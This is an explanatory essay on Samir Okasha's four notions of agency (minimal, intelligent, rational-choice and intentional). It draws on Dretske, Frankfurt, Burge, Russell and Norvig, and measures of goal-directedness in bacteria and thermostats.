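# Four notions of agency: minimal, intentional, goal-directed and rational-choice

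## What are the four notions of agency?

In the broadest sense, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a similar definition and adds that, taken loosely enough, it makes agency almost universal, since anything that changes something else acts on it. Specialists such as philosophers of action, economists and robotics engineers usually use narrower definitions, and an entity that meets one of these may not meet another.

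Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, wanted to know what people mean when they call an organism an agent. In his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), and again in *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024), he compares four definitions of an agent: minimal, intelligent, rational and intentional. Two of these names can mislead. "Intelligent agent" is a term from artificial intelligence that covers even a thermostat, so it doesn't imply cleverness. "Rational agent" comes from economics and doesn't imply reasoning, which makes "rational-choice agent" a safer name.

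### One rat and one lever

A hungry rat sits in a cage with a lever. When the lever goes down, a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat's paw moves and the lever goes down.

Did the rat move its paw, or did someone else move it? The philosopher Fred Dretske posed this question in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Okasha borrows it in Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, a podcast interview about his book. In the contrasting case an experimenter reaches into the cage and pushes the paw onto the lever. The paw may follow the same path and the pellet drops as before, yet the rat has done nothing. (Dretske's proposal, roughly, was that a doing has its cause inside the animal.)

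If we move the lever to the opposite wall, a rat that keeps pawing at the bare wall is still doing something, but a rat that finds the lever and presses it there is adjusting its behaviour to what it senses. If we then add a second lever that delivers sugar water, we can record which lever the rat presses over many trials and check whether its choices are consistent. Finally, we can ask whether the rat presses because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it.

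Each of these questions tests for one of Okasha's notions.

| Notion | Where it comes from | An agent is anything that… | Psychological demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | Everyday speech and the philosophy of behaviour | does something, as opposed to merely having something happen to it | None |
| Intelligent agent | Artificial intelligence | senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response, in stronger versions so as to reach a goal | Some way of sensing, but no mental picture of the goal |
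| Rational-choice agent | Economics | chooses consistently enough for an observer to describe it as maximising a utility function | None beyond being able to choose |
| Intentional agent | Philosophy of mind and action | has beliefs, desires and intentions that cause or guide its behaviour in the right way | A mind that represents goals and the means to them |

An observer can trace the cause of a movement to tell whether the rat moved its own paw, and rearrange the cage to see whether the rat adjusts. Neither test requires a view about the rat's mind. In its simplest form, the AI notion requires only a set of "if this, then do that" rules, so it includes thermostats and pieces of software. Even the stronger version, which adds a goal, need not involve anything mental. In Mindscape's *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha gives the example of a bacterium that swims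 up an oxygen gradient. Reaching more oxygen is its goal in the sense that it consistently moves that way and stops once it has enough. Saying that it is *trying* to get there would anthropomorphize it.

With two levers, an observer can test little about the consistency of the rat's choices beyond whether it favours the same lever from day to day under the same conditions. Suppose a third lever gives plain water, and the rat picks pellets over sugar water and sugar water over plain water. If it also picks pellets over plain water, its choices are transitive, and the observer can write down a utility function for it, which assigns each option a number such that the rat always takes the available option with the highest number. The numbers could be three for pellets, two for sugar water and one for plain water, or any others in the same order. If the rat instead picks plain water over pellets,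 its choices run in a circle and no utility function fits them, because pellets would need a higher number than sugar water, sugar water a higher number than plain water, and plain water a higher number than pellets.

This exercise doesn't depend on what goes on inside the rat. Okasha told Big Biology that the economic notion has "no psychological requirements", and he is willing to say that microbes, and perhaps gene networks, make decisions. He thinks decision-making is widespread in nature, even though mental representation of goals is not.

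### Representation, belief, desire and intention

The question about belief and wanting, by contrast, concerns what is in the rat's head. A mental representation is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, fulfilled or unfulfilled. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the food dispenser overnight. If the rat has an internal state that represents pressing the lever as a way to get food, that state was accurate yesterday and is inaccurate this morning, although nothing in the rat has changed. The spring under the lever also bears traces of every past press, but nobody would call it mistaken once the dispenser is disconnected. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The term is broader than the everyday word "intentional", since a belief about tomorrow's weather has intentionality without being deliberate.

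It is hard to say where representation begins. Sean Carroll, the physicist who hosts Mindscape, asked Okasha whether a bacterium might have one bit's worth of mental representation, indicating which direction has more nutrients. Okasha answered with an imaginary microbe whose internal state varies with the oxygen around it and helps to determine what the microbe does, though he thinks real bacteria do not work like this. One might well say that such a state represents the oxygen level. He was less sure that it would be a *mental* representation, since that may require having a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the nature of mental representation among the most controversial questions in the philosophy of mind, so what the intentional notion requires is clear in general but disputed in borderline cases.

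Three kinds of mental state matter most for intentional agency. A belief represents how things are. A desire represents a state of affairs to be brought about and moves the agent to bring it about. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire that doesn't match it is only unfulfilled. An intention is a commitment to a course of action. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, the two philosophers who did most to shape the modern debate, followed Aristotle in linking intentional action to a short piece of practical reasoning, with one premise giving the goal and the other the agent's view of how to reach it. For the rat, the goal would be to get food, the second premise would be that pressing the lever brings food, and the conclusion would be to press the lever.

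Davidson at first held that an intention is just a matching belief and desire. Most philosophers of action have since abandoned this view, many influenced by Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in planning. Someone may want to spend August in Norway and also want to spend it at home finishing a book. Forming an intention to go to Norway settles the matter in a way that more desire would not, and the person can then start buying tickets. A rat that presses a lever because of what it believes and wants would count as an intentional agent on Davidson's early account, but whether rats ever commit themselves to anything would remain an open question.

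Even the rat's desire for food is harder to establish than it looks. The philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out in 2001 that drives can sometimes explain behavior as well as desires do, where a drive is a more basic mechanism that need not represent anything. Perhaps hunger makes the rat restless, and past pellets have strengthened its habit of pressing the lever whenever it is restless nearby. The presses would look the same to an observer, but no state of the rat would be about food. The encyclopedia entry adds that an intentional agent must not only have beliefs and desires but also be able to put them together and treat them as premises, a condition that Anscombe and Davidson both stressed.

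### Having a mental state and behaving as if one had it

People often speak as if things had wants that they do not have. Okasha's example is the suitcase that "doesn't want to close", which may be useful to say but is not literally true. Biologists talk in a similar way for more serious purposes. In Wilson's example, from a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a biologist may treat a cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive and its spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. This describes what the spines are for without implying that the cactus thinks.

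An as-if description predicts or organises behaviour without claiming that the states it mentions exist inside the system. The economist's utility function is one example. Saying that the rat maximises utility means that its presses fit a pattern, and the utility numbers are part of the observer's description. The claim that the rat believes that pressing brings food is usually meant more literally, as a claim about a state in the rat that helps to move its paw. Wilson cites Carrie Figdor, who goes much further and defends the view that psychological words apply literally to many nonhuman things, including whole animals and single neurons.

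In his early work, Daniel Dennett held that nature contains no division between real and as-if beliefs, and that the only question worth asking is whether it helps to treat a creature as having beliefs and desires. Okasha calls this idea profound without endorsing it, and thinks Dennett later retreated from it to some extent. Most defenders of the standard philosophical theory of action are realists, who hold that it is right to ascribe a belief to a creature only if it has an internal state with the right content.

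If Dennett's early view were correct, whether the rat believes anything would depend on whether assuming that it does predicts its presses. The intentional notion would then be much closer to the economist's, since both would describe patterns in behaviour. Okasha's fourfold division makes most sense on the realist view, on which an organism either has a mental representation of its goal or lacks one. He does take from Dennett the use of explanatory value as evidence. Biologists understand fairly well how a plant grows towards the light, and adding that the plant *wants* light explains nothing further, which he takes as some indication that the ascription is not literally true. The inference is weaker in the other direction because, as the suitcase shows, a description can be useful but false.

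### From one notion to several

For a long time philosophers of action worked almost entirely with the intentional notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this habit to Aristotle and Hume, and its modern form to Anscombe (1957) and Davidson (1963), who both explained action in general in terms of intentional action. Suppose you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about. On their account, alerting the burglar is something you did because the same event was also your turning on the light, which you did intentionally. Unintentional actions therefore depend on intentional ones, so a creature that never acts intentionally never acts. In 1982 Davidson added that only a creature with language has the attitudes that intentional action requires. On that view, the pressing done by the rat in the cage is not an action.

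Intentional human action is the obvious place to begin for anyone chiefly interested in who must answer for what. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, contrasts being chased by a dog with being chased by a person. The dog may have reasons for chasing you, but it would be pointless to ask for them, whereas a person owes you an answer. Not everyone has started there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action mentions Buddhist and Japanese discussions of action without a self, and a reading of the *Daode Jing* on which the highest human agency is in some sense beyond reason.

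The approach ran into difficulty when philosophers turned to simpler creatures. A theory that explains all agency by beliefs, desires and intentions cannot account for organisms that have none of these but still seem to do things. Pacherie (2026) makes the same criticism in *Agency*, arguing that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Some critics rejected the older account of action outright. Others, more mildly, said that it describes one kind of agency, perhaps the central kind, and that more basic kinds need no mental representation. Okasha's division belongs with this milder response.

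Writers use these terms in different ways. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues use "minimal agency" for something that bacteria have. It involves a goal and metabolic self-maintenance, which is far more than Okasha's minimal agent needs. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello sorts human ancestors into goal-directed agents (early vertebrates), intentional agents (early mammals) and rational agents (early apes), with shared agency arriving in early humans. These are all types of psychological agent, so his "rational" means something very different from the economist's. Ferrero notes that "intentional" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading it means little more than having a purpose, possibly one that the creature mentally represents, so a rat might well qualify. The strong reading also requires planning, knowledge of what one is doing and a readiness to give reasons for it, and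 rats fall far short of that.

Okasha places his four notions in "some sort of rough hierarchy", with the intentional agent as the most demanding, the minimal agent as the least, and the AI and economic notions somewhere in between. The AI notion sets a condition on how a thing responds to its surroundings, while the economic notion sets one on how its choices fit together. The definitions alone therefore do not establish the ordering, which has to be tested against cases.

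## What does it take merely to do something?

The weakest of Okasha's four notions depends on the difference between what an entity does and what happens to it. Grammar is a poor guide to that difference, because almost anything can be the subject of an active verb in English. Ferrero points out that "making things happen" is too broad a description of agency, since it could cover the sun causing sunburn or vinegar curdling milk. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske suggested looking at where the cause of a movement lies.

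### Dretske's criterion

An entity does something if the proximate cause of its movement, roughly the nearest cause that matters, lies inside it. When an experimenter pushes a rat's paw, the cause is outside the rat, so the rat does nothing. Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that Dretske reserved the word "behavior" for a process in which an internal state or event causes a bodily movement. The movement is only the visible product of that process. Dretske was explaining behaviour and did not present this as a definition of agency, but Okasha borrowed it as one.

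Inner causes usually have outer causes. Suppose a rat sees a light come on in its cage and presses a lever. The light starts the process, but pressing the lever is still something the rat does, because the light causes it through an internal state of the rat.

The same holds for machines. Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. Heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the motor. Dretske calls this account of how the heat opens the door a triggering explanation. A structuring explanation would cover why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace, perhaps because the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. By Dretske's criterion, the whole apparatus opens itself even though a person wired it, because the person's contribution explains the wiring and not why the door opens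 on a particular day. The door panel alone does nothing, because a motor outside it pulls it up.

Living things provide many more examples. The cells that set the heart's rhythm are in the heart's wall, so beating is something a heart does. Someone else's remark may set off a blush, but the blushing person's own nerves widen the blood vessels in the face. A dividing cell pulls its own chromosomes apart. A swimming bacterium turns its own flagella, the filaments that propel it, whereas a bacterium in a current may simply drift. Okasha adds mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's chemical fuel, and swarming insect colonies. All of these need suitable surroundings, but he treats those surroundings as background conditions, not proximate causes.

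He thinks a species fails the test. Extinction happens to a species when all its members die, and speciation happens to it when it splits into two lineages that diverge, even though we say that a species "went" extinct or "produced" a daughter species. The location of the causes can't be the whole reason for this verdict. If the last dodos had died of old age, each death would have had a cause inside a dodo, and so in a sense inside the species, but going extinct still wouldn't be something the species did. The species seems to lack a process that belongs to it as a whole and brings the result about. A colony also consists of separate animals, but they respond to one another, and their interaction produces the swarm.

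Minimal agency does not require a mind. The internal cause, C, may be a belief, a bent strip of metal or the concentration of a chemical, and in each case the movement, M, counts as the entity's doing for the same reason. Dretske did want beliefs and reasons to help explain behaviour, but he put them in the structuring explanation, which explains why C leads to M and not to something else.

### What counts as inside?

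When a doctor taps below a patient's kneecap, a signal runs to the spinal cord, another runs back to the thigh, and the lower leg kicks. The nearest cause is a contracting muscle, which is part of the leg, so the leg seems to be what kicks. A nerve cell firing in the spinal cord is one step further back. It is outside the leg but inside the patient, so if we count it as the cause, the patient kicks. The doctor's hammer is a few steps further back still. A "proximate" cause is one close to the movement, but the word doesn't specify how close.

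Electrical stimulation raises the same problem. Lockery and Stich note that artificially stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can be enough to produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink. The nearest cause of the scratch is inside the animal, yet most of us would say the experimenter made it happen. In their account of Dretske, the internal cause has to be *salient*. This probably gives the right answer here, because the experimenter's switch stands out. But what stands out depends partly on who is asking. A physiologist tracing the path from nerve to muscle might pick a different cause from someone who wants to know who is to blame.

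The boundary can also be too wide. The cause of the rat's press is inside the rat, but it is also inside the cage and the laboratory. If containing the cause were enough, the laboratory would press the lever too. We therefore need to know which things count as entities with an inside of their own. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that agency stems from a particular kind of functional integration that gives living systems causal power over themselves. If that is right, being inside an entity takes more than being physically contained in it, since the parts of a rat work together in a way that the rat and the laboratory do not. Babcock and McShea's own account relies on hierarchical structure and control.

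Integration doesn't help decide whether a radium atom does something when it decays. Its nucleus eventually emits a particle, and this needs no outside trigger. If C can be the instability of the nucleus, then an internal state causes the movement, and the atom does something. If C has to be an event that triggers the movement, the atom doesn't do anything, because on the usual reading of quantum mechanics there is no such event. The theory gives a probability of decay over any period, but nothing in it determines when the decay happens. Dretske's formula allows C to be a state, which seems to favour the first answer. That answer need not trouble Okasha, who accepts that many non-living things are minimal agents.

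A more serious worry is that people can be passive in movements that start inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action lists coughing, sneezing, blinking, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure as things that a person has "done" in some minimal sense, although the person is usually passive throughout. Ferrero says that he is not the agent when his arm spasms or when someone else grabs and moves it. Dretske's criterion separates these two cases, because the spasm starts inside. The criterion therefore marks a real difference between movements that come from within a body and movements imposed on it, but this is not quite the difference between being active and being passive, which the stricter accounts try to capture.

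### Guidance by the agent

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt wanted to explain the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). His answer focuses on whether the agent guides a movement while it is under way, rather than on how the movement begins. A spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, so its walking is an active doing, though a low-level one.

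A person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement is useful, and a mechanism inside the person adjusts it to the light, but the person does not guide it, so it is not something the person does. Heartbeats, blushes and most sneezes are not actions for the same reason, though someone who turns a sneeze into their elbow is guiding part of it.

Guidance also covers some cases that fit Dretske's criterion awkwardly. Ferrero observes that an agent may let the wind blow in its sails, or roll downhill, and intervene only if the course needs correcting. The force that moves a sailing boat comes from outside both boat and sailor, but a sailor who is watching the course, and is able and ready to correct it, is sailing and not merely drifting.

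Frankfurt used animals to argue against the view that intentions distinguish actions from other events. A spider's walking doesn't merely happen to it, yet the spider presumably has no intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions. If they have them, the example no longer shows that action can occur without intention, although the spider's guidance of its movements might still better explain what makes walking active. Frankfurt also objected that the standard causal theory, which explains actions by the mental states that cause them, leaves out the agent's guidance during the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of that theory have since argued that it can explain guidance, but *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's idea as an alternative to causal theories.

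Defining doing in terms of guidance risks circularity, because guiding is itself something an agent does. This can be easy to miss in the spider example. To avoid the circle, we need an independent way of telling when a control mechanism's work counts as the agent's own. It would have to explain why the nerve circuits that move the spider's legs count as the spider guiding itself, while the circuit that widens my pupils does not count as me guiding my pupils.

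### The whole organism

Tyler Burge published an account of "primitive agency" in 2009 and developed it in a book the following year. According to *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019), an action, for Burge, is functional behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". It needs no beliefs, desires or intentions, and Burge accuses philosophers who require them of "hyper-intellectualizing" agency. He thinks agency probably extends to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae. But he agrees with his opponents that action is only a part of behaviour, so not everything an organism does in Dretske's sense counts as action.

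Burge's requirement mainly excludes parts of organisms. A heart may beat by itself, but it isn't an organism, and its beating isn't something the whole animal does. Okasha reads Burge as also trying to exclude prokaryotes, which are cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria. If that reading is correct, Burge distinguishes a swimming paramecium from a swimming bacterium, while Dretske's criterion does not.

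Burge's general formula depends on the word "central", which Pollon argues Burge never makes precise enough. Pollon considers two physical structures that might serve as the centre, the cell nucleus and the central nervous system. The second would exclude the paramecium, which has no nerves. In his view, the formula cannot be properly reconciled with the examples of action and mere behaviour meant to support it. It is so loose that it could fit a theory that restricts action to creatures with beliefs and desires, or one that attributes action to everything that moves. No observation of an organism could then refute the formula, so Pollon concludes that it is trivial.

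The charge seems fair against the formula but does less damage to the idea behind it. Even without a definition of "central", the contrast between whole and part distinguishes some cases clearly enough, such as an animal walking and its heart beating. But it fails for reflexes and single cells, where we need it most.

Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He says something has basic agency if it moves itself through its surroundings towards the best overall place, given several needs that may compete. His examples are the freshwater alga *Chlamydomonas*, which swims in response to light, and the tiny crustacean *Daphnia*, which travels up and down in the water each day. Both use more than one kind of sensory information and trade one need off against another. But the proposal puts heavy emphasis on changing place, and a sea anemone can close its tentacles on a fish, or a rat already at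 a lever can press it, without going anywhere.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with examples that are hard to classify, including a small wheeled robot, a bird gliding on the wind, a primitive cell pumping ions across its membrane and the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease. They say most definitions can't settle such cases because those definitions use words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Their own definition requires an agent to meet three conditions.

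The first condition is *individuality*, which means that the system must define its own boundary with its surroundings. An observer may decide that a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace", but nothing in these objects joins them together or separates them from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots usually get their unity in a similar way, from their mechanical structure and from a designer's or observer's view of what counts as working well. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore define their own boundaries, and living organisms appear to do so. This condition also excludes the laboratory that presses a lever, since its boundary exists only because someone built the walls and treats what they enclose as one thing.

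The next condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is close to Dretske's idea that the cause lies inside. The system must be a source of activity and not merely undergo outside forces. One way to make this precise is to ask whether the system supplies the energy. A cell uses its own energy when it pumps ions or swims along a chemical gradient, but not when it bursts because water has flooded in. The gliding bird is a counterexample to this proposal, because the wind supplies nearly all the energy while the bird directs its flight with slight movements of its wings. Another approach is statistical and looks for changes in the system that reliably precede changes in its surroundings. But the usual measures assume, for example, that the statistical pattern stays stable over time, and complex systems may not meet such assumptions. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that an agent as a whole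 modulates its interaction with the environment from within. They add that no local mechanism inside the system may be what drives it to act. This would exclude the knee jerk, and it brings their view close to Burge's.

Finally, *normativity* requires the system to regulate its activity by a norm, a standard by which the activity can go well or badly. The full definition suggests that in the simplest cases the norm comes from self-maintenance, since an agent adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings and so helps keep itself in existence. A bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong by that standard, but a radium atom has no standard of its own by which decaying early would be a failure. The Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient, but it is hard to name anything the patient achieves or fails to achieve by trembling.

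These conditions are much stricter than Dretske's, but they demand no more mental capacity. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and they argue that even very simple protocells, chemical systems with some of the organisation of a living cell, can satisfy the conditions. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), require goal-directedness as well as internal causation, so that, roughly, an entity must both move of its own accord and tend towards some state.

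Moreno and Mossio, like Barandiaran and colleagues, use the label "minimal agency" for their stricter notion. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske's work and uses the phrase for the most basic distinction between agents and everything else. So a claim that hearts or thermostats "lack minimal agency" need not contradict Okasha. There is still a substantive question about which distinction is worth drawing, and Pacherie takes it up in her 2026 book, where she considers what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to be genuine agency.

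### Which entities pass?

The table applies the accounts to particular cases. Some of the verdicts are the proponents' own, and others follow from their definitions.

| Case | Dretske | Frankfurt | Burge | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A species goes extinct | No | No | No | No |
| A radium atom decays | Arguably | No | No | No |
| A thermostat-controlled garage door opens | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
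| A heart beats | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person's pupils widen | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bacterium swims | Yes | Unclear | No, on Okasha's reading | Yes |
| A paramecium swims | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A spider walks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bacteria cause the most disagreement. The philosopher Fulda regards them as natural agents that respond to the opportunities their surroundings offer. He argues that we should not have to choose between treating them as mere automata and crediting them with full-blown cognition, because their behaviour is too adaptive for a mere machine but lacks the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive agents have.

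Frankfurt's test is hardest to apply to bacteria. In a person, we can contrast the circuit that widens the pupils with the person who decides where to look. A bacterium has chemical pathways that control its flagella, and it is not obvious what else in the cell could be guiding it. We cannot tell by watching it swim whether those pathways amount to the bacterium guiding itself or whether it is a collection of mechanisms with no agent among them.

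## What does flexible, goal-directed behaviour require?

The best-known definition of an agent in artificial intelligence comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995). They define an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An actuator is any part that affects the surroundings, such as a motor or a loudspeaker, and a percept is whatever the sensors pick up at one moment. They describe an agent's behaviour by a function that takes its whole history of percepts and gives its next action.

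One of their examples is a robot that vacuums two rooms. Its sensors register which room it is in and whether the floor there is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. This gives four possible histories after one reading, sixteen after two, and about 1.4 million histories of up to ten readings. An engineer could list an action for each of these histories in a table and build a robot that looks up its next move there. Another robot could make exactly the same moves using a few lines of code. Both robots would have the same function, because the function describes what an agent does but not how it does it.

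Russell and Norvig offer their definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 after someone types 2 + 2, but they see little point in doing so.

### From reflexes to represented goals

The psychological demand depends on the agent's internal design, and Russell and Norvig distinguish several kinds. A *simple reflex agent* acts only on its current percept. The cleaning robot might follow two rules, which are to vacuum if the floor is dirty and to go to the other room if it is clean. It has no memory, so once both rooms are clean it will keep moving between them until its battery runs out.

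A *model-based agent* keeps an internal state that depends on earlier percepts, and has some information about how the world changes on its own and in response to the agent's actions. The robot could store the fact that the other room was clean a minute ago, and stop. If a child then drops a biscuit in that room, the stored state becomes inaccurate. Because its state can be inaccurate, this is the first design that contains something like a representation, although fixed rules still determine what the robot does with it.

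A *goal-based agent* also stores a description of the situation to bring about, such as both rooms clean and the robot back on its charging stand. It uses its model to work out which actions would lead there. An engineer can make it do something new by changing only the goal and keeping the same model, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules. This resembles the practical reasoning that Anscombe and Davidson described, though it is a further question whether the stored goal and model amount to a desire and a belief.

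A goal only divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't. A *utility-based agent* assigns numbers to outcomes, so it can weigh a quick, noisy clean against a slow, quiet one, or a safe route against one where it may get stuck. Unlike the economist's utility function, these numbers are inside the machine and help produce its choices.

A *learning agent* has a component that compares the agent's results with some standard and alters its rules, model or goals accordingly. Russell and Norvig allow any of the other designs to learn, so learning isn't a level above them. For example, a reflex robot could gradually adjust how long it vacuums a dirty patch without storing a description of a clean room.

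The word "agent" covers both machines that store no information about the world and machines that plan with models and represented goals, so we learn very little about how something works internally from knowing that it is an intelligent agent.

### A thermostat at work

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 19 degrees and off when it is above 21. Between those temperatures it leaves the heater as it is. The room warms by 2 degrees every ten minutes with the heater on and cools by 1 degree every ten minutes with it off.

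| Minute | Temperature | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | Switches on |
| 10 | 20 | Stays on |
| 20 | 22 | Switches off |
| 30 | 21 | Stays off |
| 40 | 20 | Stays off |
| 50 | 19 | Stays off |
| 60 | 18 | Switches on |

The room is at 20 degrees at minute 10 and again at minute 40, but the heater is on the first time and off the second, so the current temperature alone doesn't determine what the thermostat does. The position of its switch stores one bit of information, which is whether the last reading outside the 19-to-21 band was low or high. Strictly speaking, this makes the thermostat a little more than a simple reflex agent, though few people would call the position of a switch a mental state. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees would be a simple reflex agent.

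If we cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat still senses the temperature and flips its switch at 19 and 21 degrees. It satisfies the bare definition as well as before, but the temperature of the room now follows the weather. Suppose we then reconnect the wire, and someone opens a window at minute 30 and shuts it when the room has fallen to 17 degrees. The heater comes on, and twenty minutes later the room is at 21.

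The bare definition therefore requires only responsiveness. Pursuing a goal is a further condition, which depends on how the responses affect the surroundings as well as on how they follow from what the sensors detect.

### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed an account of this further condition, in work that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, attribute to them the claim that negative feedback must govern all goal-directed behaviour. In negative feedback, a deviation produces a response that reduces it. When a room gets too cold, a thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the room. When a homing torpedo veers away from a ship, it uses the ship's sound to steer back towards it.

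The account has difficulty explaining behaviour directed at a goal that is missing. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which could send back a signal to guide the search. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon may use plenty of feedback to hold its course, but none of it can come from the stream.

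The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems by two properties. A system has *plasticity* if it can reach the same state from different starting points and by different routes. It has *persistence* if changes in some of its parts compensate for changes in others, so that it stays on course despite disturbances. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. If we drink a lot, the kidneys excrete more water, and if we sweat, they excrete less.

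Nagel didn't want to count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, although it seems to have both properties, since it comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it and rolls back if we nudge it. He added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. A thermostat meets this condition because someone could wire it so that a cold room turns the heater off, but the marble doesn't because gravity always pulls it back down the side of the bowl.

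Lee and McShea set aside the search for an exact definition and tried to measure the two properties. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. If something moves along a line, chance alone would make half its moves good ones, so R is 0.5. An entity that makes 70 good moves out of 100 then has a persistence of 0.4, one that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that wanders at random scores about 0.

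They measure plasticity by comparing the length of an entity's path with its starting distance from the goal. Plasticity is one half if each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, and 1 if it adds only one metre. Persistence and plasticity can differ. For example, someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring her slightly closer, has high persistence and low plasticity.

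Lee and McShea applied the persistence measure to the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily along its length. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction, and its straight runs last longer when the concentration is increasing. Lee and McShea filmed the bacteria and checked every half second whether each one had moved up or down the gradient. Over most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, which means that 52 of every 100 moves were up the gradient. Persistence was clearly higher where the chemical was scarcest and fell to about zero where the chemical was most concentrated.

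A bias of 52 to 48 would be easy to miss in a single bacterium, yet over many moves it carries a population up the gradient. Such a small bias also makes goal-directedness look like a matter of degree. But Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and nobody can calculate a score without first deciding what the goal is. If a bacterium is attracted to both light and food, for example, an investigator measuring its pursuit of food has to treat the light as interference, and vice versa.

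### Which goal?

This dependence on the investigator leads to the main objection to behavioural accounts of goal-directedness. Okasha argues that a system's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. The thermostat's goal might be to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees or, equally, to keep its metal strip from bending too far, since in ordinary use anything that achieves one also achieves the other.

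DiFrisco and Gawne, who doubt that biology needs a general notion of agency, point out that the tests of persistence and plasticity can count absurd outcomes as goals. Animals and plants tend towards death from many starting points and despite many interruptions, so they meet both tests, but it would be odd to call death their goal. Many living things also tend to end up in contact with the ground because of gravity, but if we counted that as a goal, we would have to say that stones have it too.

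The *E. coli* experiment contains a more realistic case. The bacteria are attracted to the chemical in the channel but cannot metabolise it. We could say that their goal is the chemical itself, the food it falsely signals, or a higher reading on their sensors. All three descriptions predict the same swimming behaviour.

Such difficulties lead Okasha to doubt, more generally, whether the processes biologists have called goal-directed have much in common beyond reminding us of a person aiming at something. These processes include a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salamander's regrowth of a lost leg and a salmon's return to its stream, and understanding how one of them works doesn't help us understand the others. If the resemblance to a person is all they share, we would be projecting goals onto nature rather than discovering them there. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people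 see purposes where there are none.

### Does selection history fix the goal?

For living things, DiFrisco and Gawne identify goal-directedness with adaptation by natural selection, so that an organism's goals are the outcomes that enhanced the fitness of its ancestors. This allows finding a mate to be a goal but excludes touching the ground because of gravity. They also use selection to correct human intuition. Male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and bleeding in the gut, and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. Whether such frantic mating is adaptive, despite seeming self-destructive, depends on how many offspring it produces.

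Explaining goals by past selection also allows for mistakes. Some insects lay their eggs on panes of glass or car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Their current behaviour alone would suggest that shiny surfaces are the goal, but past selection explains why we want to say that something has gone wrong.

But what selection favoured may differ from what behaviour tracks. The philosopher Larry Wright observed that freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and that experiments with artificial light show them seeking a fairly constant level of light. Okasha thinks the evolutionary benefit probably comes from something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The plankton's goal could then be avoiding predators, if a goal is what selection favoured, or reaching a certain brightness, if a goal is what the plankton adjust to. Knowing their evolutionary history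 doesn't tell us which to call the goal. Okasha notes that even for a single chain of causes, picking out one effect as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

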